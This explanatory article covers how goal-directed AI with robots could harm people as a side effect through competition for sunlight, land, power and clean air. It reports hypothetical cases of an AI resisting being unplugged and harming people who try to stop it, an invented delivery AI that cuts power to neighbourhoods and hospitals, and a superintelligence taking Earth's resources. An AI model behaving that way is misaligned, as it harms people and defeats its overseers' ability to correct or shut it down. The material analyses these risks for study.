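# Side effects of goal-directed AI with robots: conflicts over sunlight, infrastructure and pollution

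## What it means for a machine to harm people as a side effect

One risk that researchers attribute to advanced artificial intelligence is harm that neither its builders nor the AI intends. In the typical scenario, an AI controls robots, factories or power plants and pursues a goal unrelated to hurting anyone, but its plan uses up sunlight, land, water, electricity or clean air that people need to live. No AI has done this with robots on any large scale, so researchers rely heavily on arguments, calculations and experiments on existing systems.

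A goal-directed AI chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome, and it changes its plan when something blocks it. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it reacts to temperature without predicting anything and has no second plan if the boiler fails. A program that finds a new delivery route when a bridge closes does qualify, to a small degree. Physical agency is the ability to change the material world through robots, factories, vehicles or control of infrastructure. The scenarios require both properties, but a system can have one without the other. A chess program on a laptop is goal-directed but has almost no physical agency, and a bulldozer has plenty of physical agency but no goals.

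A side effect of a plan is a consequence that the planner neither aims at nor needs for its goal. It can be major and foreseen, although the phrase suggests otherwise in everyday speech. A dam builder may know exactly which villages the reservoir will flood, but the flooding is still a side effect of making electricity. Most of the side effects discussed here arise from resource conflicts, in which a machine's plan and human life need the same limited sunlight, land, water, power, material or clean air.

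### Side effects, means, malfunctions and misuse

Harm is a side effect of an AI's plan if the plan would still work without the harm. For example, an AI that runs the pumps on a large farm to get the biggest possible harvest might draw down the groundwater until the wells in the next village run dry. The farm would do just as well if the villagers had water piped from elsewhere, so the harm to them is a side effect.

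Harm is not a side effect when the machine uses it as a means to its goal. The standard example is a chess-playing robot that the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The robot's goal is to win games, and it can't win any while unplugged. If it can predict what unplugging leads to, it has a reason to prevent being unplugged, even though no programmer gave it an instinct for self-protection. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro adds that if a person keeps trying to stop the robot, it will form a subgoal of stopping that person permanently. The robot's plan depends on this harm, because the robot will be switched off if the person stays free to act.

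A malfunction causes harm because something is wrong with the machine. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk), reproduces an example from the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the example, a missile defence system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack that kills billions. A more accurate system with the same goal would not have launched the counterattack. Misuse differs in that a person supplies the harmful goal, as when a commander orders an autonomous weapon to fire on a village and the weapon works correctly.

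Malfunctions and side effects need to be kept apart because they respond differently to improvements in the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, an early treatise on building machines with a lasting concern for humans, argues that an AI learns from its innocent errors, so they become rarer as it gets smarter. Observers should therefore expect to see about a hundred such errors before one that damages the machine's concern for people. This argument is reassuring about malfunctions, but it does not apply to the farm, where a smarter pump controller with the same goal empties the aquifer faster.

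Harm that begins as a side effect can also become a means to the AI's goal. If the villagers start sabotaging the pumps, the farm AI gains a reason to stop them, and harming them becomes a way to do so.

### Why different goals call for the same resources

Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why a machine with a harmless goal would seek so much water, energy or land. It is the claim that machines with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as energy, matter and security.

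An AI whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible will win more if it looks further ahead, which takes more computation. Computation takes chips and electricity, which in turn take factories, power plants, raw materials and space to put it all. Almost the same needs follow if the goal is proving theorems or making paperclips. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro stated as a general rule that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources can usually produce a better outcome. He called the resulting subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

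How far the tendency goes depends on the shape of the goal. Let $U(r)$ be the most a machine can expect to achieve with $r$ units of energy or matter, and let $c$ be what it gives up to get one more unit, measured against the same goal (the fuel, the time, the chance that the attempt fails). It gains by taking the next unit whenever

$$U(r+1) - U(r) > c.$$

For an open-ended goal, such as maximizing wins or paperclips, the left side may shrink as $r$ grows but it stays above zero, so only the cost $c$ can stop the machine. The loss to whoever was using that unit of land or water is not in $c$ unless the designers put it there or the losers can make trouble. In this literature, indifference means giving human welfare no weight, as distinct from hostility. Yudkowsky wrote that converting the whole solar system might add only a very minor increment to the machine's success, and that the conversion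 would still be worth doing if the goal gave no value to what was there before.

With a bounded goal, by contrast, extra resources eventually stop helping. If the task is to deliver one parcel by noon, then once the van has enough fuel, another tankful adds no utility, so $U(r+1) - U(r)$ is zero. Yudkowsky discussed an extreme version called a once-off goal, which no later event can undo once the machine has achieved it. After that point, even the machine's own survival adds no utility.

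A machine with a bounded goal can still put unbounded effort into it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom identified this problem, which *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made ten, it can still try to become more certain that there really are ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is 99.9% sure of its count and one more camera would make it 99.99% sure. The camera adds only 0.0009 of a success, but stopping adds nothing, so the machine builds the camera, and then perhaps a better one. To make the machine stop when its job is done, a designer also has to limit the certainty it seeks or penalize it for the resources it uses.

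So open-ended aims can arise indirectly, through convergent subgoals. But convergence is also a weaker claim than it can sound. Yudkowsky, in the same treatise, denied that convergent subgoals were a "killer problem". He argued that a subgoal's usefulness for most goals does not override what a particular machine's goals contain. If those goals include a real concern for people, turning people into computers is a bad plan by the machine's own standards, however much computing power it would yield. In his account, convergence predicts what an AI would do if its concern for people had failed or never existed. Omohundro conceded much the same thing with his qualifier "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were sympathetic to the argument, described the case up to then as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalise it in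 *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest example in common use is a machine that proves theorems. Russell and Norvig write that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, "once suggested" that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. The attribution is secondhand, and Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him.

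In his 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky warned against letting a servant, human or programmed, choose how to achieve a goal. The wider the range of methods people allow, he argued, the more they expose themselves to accidents they may not notice until it is too late to turn back. He compared this to the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*. With a machine, the danger arises when a person sets the goal and nobody checks the means the machine chooses. He thought the ultimate risk would come with goal-achieving programs that make themselves more powerful, where "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the machine's goals ahead of human ones.

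In Yudkowsky's version, which he named the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He thought this could happen in two ways. The machine might care about people but malfunction by failing to think far enough ahead to notice that the conversion would kill them. He thought this was avoidable, because even a crude check on how many grams of matter an action affects would prompt the machine to think harder, and smaller errors of the same type would show up in the laboratory first. Alternatively, the designers might make the proof the machine's only goal. The machine would then make no error, but its goal would leave out the context of the original request, which is that someone wants the answer but not badly enough to kill six billion people for it. Yudkowsky said that building such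 a machine would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he also observed that milder forms of the same mistake were among the more common proposals from people who wanted to keep AI under control.

Omohundro gave the argument its general form in 2008. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he spoke after Ron Arkin, who had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could be harmful too. Much of the harm his chess robot does, such as resisting shutdown, breaking into other computers and stealing resources, is a means to its goal. Its drive to acquire resources bears most directly on side effects, because it gives a machine with no interest in people a reason to use the resources they live on.

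The most quoted sentence on the subject comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In context, he was describing an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange the solar system without opposition. People often repeat the line as if it described any advanced AI.

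The line is also an awkward example of a side effect. If the machine can use the atoms in human bodies, sparing people leaves it slightly less material, so by the test above the harm is closer to a means. In a later wording, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted in order to answer it, Yudkowsky makes this clearer by saying that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost to a machine that makes paperclips. However, human bodies are a very small share of the matter on Earth, and in scenarios where the machine takes people's surroundings, it doesn't need their atoms.

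In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes "infrastructure profusion" from "perverse instantiation". The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises infrastructure profusion as the transformation of large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential. In perverse instantiation, the machine satisfies its stated goal in a way its programmers did not want. Russell and Norvig give the example of an AI that is told to minimise human suffering and works out that without humans there would be no suffering. That AI would kill people to achieve its goal, whereas in infrastructure profusion the goal need not mention people, and they die as a side effect of the construction.

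The version that reached the widest audience is Stephen Hawking's. In October 2015, the physicist answered questions from Reddit users (World Economic Forum, *Stephen Hawking*, 2015). One asked what morals to reinforce in students interested in AI. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote (full reply in Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He asked readers to imagine themselves in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill, drowning the ants even though the readers bear them no ill will. After his death, World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reported the same passage, almost word for word, among his late writings.

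Another physicist, Max Tegmark, told the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, and it isn't clear which of them had it first. In Tegmark's version, the person in charge discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and goes ahead anyway. Because nobody miscalculates and nothing breaks, this is a clearer example of a side effect than either the theorem prover or the atoms. The analogy is imperfect because the ants had no part in designing the engineer, whereas people will build these machines and choose their goals, well or badly.

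### Four views of the danger

People who take these scenarios seriously hold four different views. Some think that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would by default be indifferent to humans and take what people need. Others think that sparing people would use so few of the machine's resources that even slight regard for them would be enough for it to do so. A third group sees the danger in an economy of machines, where many firms and AI systems each do something ordinary but together crowd people out. A fourth group expects ordinary engineering and institutions, such as safety standards, property law and regulation, to prevent the harm. These groups disagree about whether anyone, including the machine, could foresee such side effects. They also disagree about how fast machines could take up land, energy and the Earth's capacity to shed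 heat, whether current AI systems already pursue goals at other people's expense, and whether engineers can build a machine that limits its own side effects.

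## The scenarios: sunlight, infrastructure and pollution

People who hold these four views mostly argue about the same few scenarios. Each scenario needs an explanation for why nobody stops the machine in time, because people usually notice when they lose power. The cases below are hypothetical, except for the navigation apps that sent commuters through a small town in New Jersey.

### Solar power at three scales

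Suppose an AI runs a computing company, and its goal is to do as much computation as its budget allows. Electricity is a large part of its costs, so it plans to build its own solar farms. The best sites are flat, well drained and close to roads and power lines, and good cropland tends to have the same features. The company outbids farmers for this land, and its robots install the panels.

If this goes on for long enough, farmers grow less food and prices rise. The people who suffer most may be poor households in grain-importing countries who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who take no part in the activity that causes it. Nobody objects in time because each farmer sells willingly and one field makes no difference to the price of bread. (The AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman tell a similar story about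 a whole economy of machines.) At today's scale the conflict is avoidable, since panels can go on roofs, in deserts or above grazing sheep. It becomes unavoidable only if demand for power keeps growing after the convenient sites run out.

A machine that runs short of land could put its solar collectors in orbit, where there are no clouds and hardly any night. It could beam the power down as microwaves or use it in orbit. A few thousand collectors would not noticeably dim daylight on the ground, but an enormous number would shade the planet, cooling it and weakening harvests, and would crowd the orbits that weather satellites use. The company needed a farmer's signature to build on the ground, but nobody owns the sunlight above the atmosphere, so nobody can refuse to sell it. People without instruments would also find it hard to tell a slow dimming from a run of bad summers.

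The largest version is a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that captures much or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might build something like this, and that astronomers could look for the heat it gave off. Each collector would follow its own orbit, so the swarm could grow one piece at a time. Robots would get material by mining asteroids or taking apart a planet such as Mercury, and they would also build more robots. The AI's goal could be almost any open-ended one, including proving theorems, as in Minsky's example.

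A swarm that left no gap for Earth would end daylight and nearly all agriculture here. Whether Earth would also freeze depends on the design, because the collectors would re-emit most of the energy as infrared radiation and some of that would reach Earth. Crops can't grow on infrared, however. People fail to object in time because the first collectors block almost nothing, and once the loss is obvious the builder is millions of kilometres away with far more industry than Earth has. The builder could leave a gap, and how much leaving one would matter to it is one of the main points of disagreement between the four views.

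### A city's power and roads

An AI doesn't need new land if it can redirect a city's existing infrastructure. In this invented example, a city gives an AI control of its traffic lights, its electricity switches and the robot crews that repair both. The AI also runs a fleet of electric delivery vans, and its goal is to earn as much as possible from parcels that arrive before noon.

The AI works out that it could deliver 20,000 more parcels each morning if the vans drew another 5 megawatts for four hours. The grid has no spare capacity, so the power has to come from other users. Five megawatts is roughly what 5,000 homes use. If each parcel earns \$2 and electricity costs \$100 per megawatt-hour, the AI's calculation is

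$$20{,}000 \times \$2 \;-\; 20\ \text{MWh} \times \$100 \;=\; \$38{,}000 \text{ a day.}$$

Suppose the households would pay \$5,000 per megawatt-hour to avoid a blackout. They lose \$100,000 a day, but the calculation doesn't include that loss, so the AI cuts power to one neighbourhood after another.

The AI cuts grid power to hospitals because they have backup generators and are slower to complain than households. It also keeps traffic lights green along the van routes, which delays ambulances and the tankers that bring diesel for the hospital generators. The two measures are much more dangerous together than either is alone, because the disconnected hospitals depend on that diesel. Repair crews spend their mornings working on chargers, so ordinary faults take longer to fix.

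At first, every outage looks like a normal fault, and residents report it to the fault helpline. The officials who supervise the AI look at parcel figures, which are excellent. Pharmacies and shops have closed their own delivery services by the time somebody connects the outages with the vans, so switching off the fleet would be painful for the city. Utilities usually keep hospitals off the list of customers they disconnect first, so the example also assumes that someone gave the AI permission to change that list.

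### Navigation apps and residential streets

The closest real precedent is navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps, though they involve no robots. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) quotes the researcher Jane Macfarlane, who pointed out that the apps typically minimise an individual driver's travel time, regardless of whether residential streets can absorb the extra cars.

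Leonia, New Jersey, covers one square mile next to the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York City. Drivers had used the town as a shortcut for decades, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), but navigation apps then began steering thousands of cars a day through it. In South China Morning Post's *Little town near New York shuts its streets*, the police chief said that more than 2,000 vehicles often came from just one of three motorway exits. The town had about 9,200 residents and 18 police officers. In CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps*, one resident said it took her 10 to 15 minutes to get out of her own driveway, and the mayor complained of detours that saved a commuter three minutes. The apps chose routes to save drivers time, without accounting for delays to residents.

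In January 2018 the town closed 60 residential streets to outside drivers during commuting hours, with a \$200 fine. The mayor said in CBS New York's *NJ Town Wants Residential Streets Removed From Navigational Apps* that his main aim was to make the apps drop the streets from their routes. The police chief had discovered that an app would do this wherever a local law barred non-residents. Brazeal (2018) reported in *Roads for Residents Only* that the closure calmed traffic, but it also had side effects. Shops complained of losing customers, and parents driving their children to school said they were getting stopped.

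A judge then declared the town's ordinances void on 30 August 2018, because they affected a state road and the state's transport department had never approved them. By that October, when the same judge set out the history in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018), Leonia had already passed two revised ordinances. So the residents objected and got some relief fairly quickly, but they first had to pass a law that needed state approval.

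The apps could act physically only through drivers. "People will do whatever the app tells them to do," the police chief told CBS News. This makes Leonia a useful precedent for how a plan can burden people outside it, but a weak one for a machine that resists correction, because the apps' makers removed closed streets from their routes as soon as the law required it.

Leonia's figures come from officials who had a case to make, and they don't separate the apps from other causes of traffic. Better evidence comes from Los Angeles. In *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes measured a threefold increase in the flow of cars at one motorway exit between 2014 and 2017, which he called a "likely" consequence of the apps. He also found that travel times on the motorway and on some local alternatives had become equal, as one would expect if drivers keep switching to the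 faster route until no one can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it can still be bad for everyone taken together. One reason, according to *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), is that the shortcuts put cars on roads with traffic lights and stop signs, and those roads handle heavy flows less efficiently than a motorway.

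*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models Los Angeles traffic with two groups of drivers, those who know the small roads and those who don't. As the share of drivers using a routing app increased in the model, average travel time and total distance fell across the region, but traffic rose in the cities beside the motorways. The regional averages alone would have made the apps look like a success.

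Other simulations suggest the opposite. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. As more drivers followed the recommendations, cars converged on fewer roads, but these were mostly motorways and main roads. In Florence, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on such roads rose from about 18% with no one using a service to 36% with everyone using it. *Who Breathes the Detour* (2026) reports an even more favourable case, in which rerouting lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide in the simulated Swiss village of Schattdorf. However, this was a single run, and the village has several parallel streets to choose from.

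Routing for speed doesn't always hurt residents. The outcome depends on where the fast roads are. The vehicles in Schattdorf switched because another route was faster, so the residents' cleaner air was a side effect, just like the jams in Leonia.

It is also unclear how much serious harm the apps have done. Cabannes notes that Leonia reported a death on one of the affected roads and that Los Angeles recorded several crashes on a steep residential street, but he says there isn't enough data on individual journeys to measure the overall severity. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) gives some support for the danger to emergency care in the invented city. It lists blocked access to hospitals among the effects of rerouted traffic, but bases this on press reports and has no measurements.

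### Pollution that does not trouble machines

Machines and people can tolerate different surroundings. Air with half a percent of carbon monoxide can kill a person within half an hour but doesn't harm an electric motor. People need oxygen, but in a factory it rusts steel and feeds fires. Operators of some archives and automated warehouses already add nitrogen to the air to keep oxygen at around 15%, instead of the normal 21%, so that fires can't easily start.

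Suppose an AI's goal is to produce as many batteries as possible at the lowest cost. Robots run its mines, smelters and chemical plants. Filters and water treatment use energy and need maintenance, so the AI leaves them out wherever its own equipment doesn't benefit. It would probably still remove dust and acidic gases, which damage electronics, but it would have no such reason to remove carbon monoxide or keep lead out of the river. It takes up the capacity of the air, water and soil to absorb waste, and people downwind and downstream get ill.

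When a factory has human workers, they usually breathe the worst air, and their illnesses give an early warning of pollution. Their employer also has a reason to limit the pollution, because it needs them well enough to work. If robots replace the workers, both the warning and the incentive disappear. Lead in soil and solvents in groundwater build up over years, so neighbours may learn about the problem only after the damage is done. If hundreds of plants release the same substance, neighbours will also have trouble proving which one harmed them.

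Nearly all energy that is used ends up as waste heat, which a planet can shed only by radiating it to space. Even a machine with perfect filters produces it. Heat is a partial exception to the idea that pollution doesn't harm machines, because computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But a chip can run at a temperature that would burn skin, while people begin to die when humid air stays in the mid-thirties Celsius for long enough. The machines would therefore eventually have a reason to limit the heat, but well after people needed them to.

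Wild animals and plants would suffer too. For this reason, Salon's opinion essay *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022) treats superintelligence as an environmental risk and compares it with climate change as a threat to every creature on the planet.

### Drastic ways to reduce pollution

A machine can also do this sort of damage while cleaning up pollution. Stuart Russell's best-known example concerns the oceans, which become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide. *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* summarises the version from his BBC Reith Lectures, in which delegates at COP36, a future UN climate conference, ask an AI for help. They know that narrow objectives are dangerous and try to allow for it. The AI finds a chemical reaction that restores the oceans but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The delegates don't object in time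 because they check the plan only for harms they have thought of. They might, for instance, forbid toxic products and damage to fish, and this plan would pass.

Russell means the loss of oxygen to be fatal, but losing a quarter is probably not enough for that. It would leave people at sea level with about as much oxygen as there is at 2,400 metres, slightly higher than Mexico City. People who already live in high mountains and many of the sick would be in serious danger. The reaction would have to use considerably more oxygen to kill nearly everyone, but the logic of the story would be the same.

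The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives the example of a superintelligent system with an ambitious geoengineering project. *Geoengineering playing the sorcerer's apprentice*, a paper by the Council of the EU, defines geoengineering as deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's natural systems to counteract some of the effects of climate change. In the institute's example, the system wrecks ecosystems as a side effect and then treats people's attempts to stop it as a threat. From then on, the harm is a means to the system's goal, as it was for the farm AI.

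The institute doesn't say what the project is, but the best-studied proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Suppose an AI has to lower the planet's average temperature by one degree as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way is to spray over only one part of the world. The average would come down as planned, but uneven spraying could also cause fiercer Atlantic hurricanes, drought in parts of Africa and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. A Royal Society review lists these risks, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Slashdot's *Solar Geoengineering in Wrong Hands Could Wreak Climate Havoc, Scientists Warn*. The review also found strong evidence that coordinated, worldwide use over decades would lower temperatures.

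Less drastic means aren't automatically safer, either. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* lists ways that spraying particles could damage plant growth, the ozone layer and rainfall, but still judges these risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. On that view, a careful AI might be right to recommend spraying. The people who lose their rain would still want a say in where the particles go, but they may get it too late. Once the programme had run for a while, the world would be stuck with it, because stopping would quickly bring back the warming it had hidden.

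In a third version, an AI with control over power stations, factories and transport has to bring carbon emissions to zero by a fixed date. Replacing coal plants would take years, so the AI switches them off immediately, then shuts down the fertiliser works and the diesel lorries that bring food into cities. Officials don't intervene at first because each closure counts as the progress they asked for. People go cold and hungry later, when stocks run out.

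Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) describes a blunter variant, in which an AI asked to "solve climate change" calculates that the most efficient solution is to reduce the human population. This plan uses harm as a means, whereas the coal closures harm people only as a side effect. A ban on plans that aim to harm people would therefore rule out the Brookings plan but could still allow the coal closures.

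### Why a good goal can come with a bad plan

These machines pursue a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything their designers care about. For example, designers who want healthy oceans and breathable air might give a machine a target for seawater acidity. If $P$ is the score on the proxy and $Q$ is everything else people value, people want a plan with a high $P + Q$, but the machine picks the plan with the highest $P$. A benign goal ensures that $P$ is worth having but doesn't limit how far $Q$ can fall.

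This may not matter much when a machine has few options. A weak machine asked to reduce ocean acidity might suggest adding crushed limestone, much as a human chemist would. A more capable machine can search far more plans, and the highest-scoring plan may be one that no person would have considered. If fast and cheap plans tend to use up things that the proxy leaves out, as the oxygen reaction does, a better search makes the outcome worse.

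Russell compares this with asking a person for a cup of coffee. In the talk transcribed in GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he says that nobody who asks for coffee means it to be the other person's only mission in life, to the point of killing everyone else in Starbucks to get it before closing time. The listener fills in everything else they both care about. Russell objects that AI systems with a fixed objective need all of this written into the objective. His description fits a planning program better than a chatbot, which has learned a great deal about what people usually mean. But a machine's knowledge that people need oxygen protects them only if it affects which plan the machine chooses.

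Traffic routing is a small and harmless example of how a green objective can fall short when it is applied to each car separately. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated several routing services, including TomTom's eco-routing, which balances travel time against fuel use for each car. Its effect on total emissions followed much the same pattern as that of the ordinary services, because a route that saves fuel for one driver can cause a jam when thousands take it.

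| Scenario | Goal | Plan | Resource taken | Harm | Why nobody objects in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on farmland | More computation per dollar | Outbid farmers for flat, sunny land | Cropland | Dearer food, hunger among importers | Each sale is voluntary and small |
| Collectors in orbit | Steady power without land | Build ever more collectors above the atmosphere | Sunlight, useful orbits | Weaker harvests, lost satellites | Nobody owns the sunlight, and the dimming is gradual |
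| Dyson swarm | Any open-ended goal | Turn asteroids or a planet into collectors | Most of the Sun's light | Darkness and the end of farming | The first losses are tiny, and the builders are soon out of reach |
| City with robot crews (invented) | More parcels before noon | Redirect power, green lights and repairs to vans | Electricity, road space | Blackouts, delayed ambulances | Outages look like ordinary faults |
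| Navigation apps (real) | Shorter trips for each driver | Send cars down side streets | Road space in Leonia | Jams, noise, blocked driveways | Residents have no part in the routing and need a law to change it |
| Polluting factories | Cheap batteries | Leave out filters that machines don't need | Clean air, water and soil | Poisoning, overheating | No workers fall ill first, and toxins build up slowly |
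| Ocean repair | Less acidic seawater | Run a reaction that consumes oxygen | Breathable air | Suffocation, if the loss is large enough | The plan passes every check the delegates thought of |
| Geoengineering | Lower average temperature | Spray particles over part of the world | Sunlight, rainfall | Drought, storms, damaged ecosystems | The average improves, and stopping brings the heat back |
| Emissions cuts | Zero emissions by a fixed date | Switch off plants before replacements exist | Power, fertiliser, transport | Cold and hunger | Each closure counts as progress |

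## The view that an indifferent superintelligence would take what humans need

The builder of a Dyson swarm could leave a gap for Earth, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, don't expect it to. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), put their case to a general audience. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI is far more capable than humanity, so people can't stop it.
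2. More energy always serves at least one part of its goals.
3. It gives people no weight.
4. It therefore takes the sunlight and the living matter that people depend on, along with everything else it can reach.

In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares gives the basic argument that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect". He compares this to ants dying under skyscrapers. But the conclusion doesn't follow if premise 3 is false, even if the AI is extremely powerful and uses a great deal of energy.

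### Taking the Sun and the biosphere

A common reply is that Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the solar system, so a machine could mine asteroids and leave people alone. Soares answered this in a 2023 post. The machine doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, he wrote, because it can harvest both. All that matters for the biosphere is whether it holds more energy than the machine would spend on collecting it. And the machine could kill everyone without touching a living thing, because the biosphere would freeze once the machine enclosed the Sun or took it apart. (Even if the swarm's infrared prevented that, crops would still fail.)

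Soares also gave a figure. Burning a square metre of biosphere, he wrote, yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight does in a day. He admitted that he was quoting this from memory and hadn't done the calculation for years. It is easy to check roughly. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which means about $1.1\times10^{15}$ kg of dry matter. If that burns like dry wood, it releases

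$$1.1\times10^{15}\ \text{kg}\times 1.8\times10^{7}\ \text{J/kg}\approx 2\times10^{22}\ \text{J}.$$

Averaged over the whole planet, this is about 39 million joules per square metre. The ground receives about 16 million joules of sunlight per square metre per day, so the ratio is about 2.4. Most living matter is on land, where the ratio is closer to 8, and in dense rainforest it is well above 10. Soares's figure is therefore about right for land but too high for the planet as a whole.

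The Sun gives off the same $2\times10^{22}$ joules in about 50 millionths of a second, so a machine with a finished swarm would gain almost nothing from the biosphere's energy. That energy would matter more at the beginning, since it amounts to roughly thirty years of present human energy use. Soares had this early period in mind when he argued that a faster start would let the machine's probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range.

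A machine would also need enough robots to harvest both forests and sunlight. A robot that cuts down forests isn't building solar collectors, and that lost work is part of the cost $c$ that the machine weighs against each extra unit of energy. The shortage of robots would ease if they could build more robots. Until then, the machine might do better to leave the forests alone, even if it placed no value on them.

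*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI that needs only a few solar systems would start on Earth and extract its resources first. This could make the planet uninhabitable, and waste heat alone might be enough to do so. The page compares people to chimpanzees, which are endangered although hardly anyone wants to exterminate them. People clear chimpanzee habitat for land and wood, even though humanity has plenty of space elsewhere.

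Soares also expected the worst because people who have built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it. An AI that killed people to prevent this would be killing them as a means to an end, not as a side effect. That danger would remain even if the AI had all the energy it could use, so it needs a separate answer.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) in reply to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some of them had argued that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's resources. Yudkowsky worked out how much a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth.

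The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance $d$, its light has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$, and Earth, with radius $R$, blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$. Earth's share is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{R^2}{4d^2}=\frac{(6.37\times10^{6}\ \text{m})^2}{4\,(1.496\times10^{11}\ \text{m})^2}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky got this number from OpenAI's o1 model and checked only its order of magnitude, but it is correct.

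He then applied the same fraction to the \$170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and got \$77.18. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send you \$77.18. Readers objected that Arnault does give money to charity. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that Arnault could easily spend \$77 on anything he wanted, but being rich doesn't make him want any particular thing. This seems right, and it is enough to defeat the argument from the size of the solar system. The machine would lose little by sparing Earth when it has the rest of the solar system, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so.

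The \$77 figure might be too low, because it counts only the light that hits Earth. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so if the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across for people to see the whole Sun. A gap that size would let out about 13 millionths of the Sun's light, most of which would miss Earth. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is more than \$2 million. The builder could recover nearly all of the escaping light, but would have to build extra collectors behind the gap. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that Earth would receive infrared from the swarm on top of its normal sunlight, so the builder would have to shield the planet or send the heat elsewhere.

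Keeping people alive takes much less energy than Earth receives from the sun. Yudkowsky estimated 100 watts per person, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Ordinary farming would need at least a hundred times more, because crops store only around 1% of the light they receive, but that is still a small share. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that valued people would have enough energy to keep them alive even in a small solar system.

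### Why trade might not protect people

Perhaps people could trade their labor for sunlight. One reason to think so is the economic principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in units of energy. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video.

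Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but says it assumes both parties continue to exist. In the same example, a person running on 100 watts uses about 8.6 million joules a day. Even if all of that energy went into cat videos, the person would make only 864 of them, and the AI could make the same number with about 17,000 joules. If the AI took the person's 8.6 million joules, it could make 432,000 videos. The AI does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but far better still by taking their energy. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which could still be sent to the glue factory after cars arrived because their work didn't always pay for their hay.

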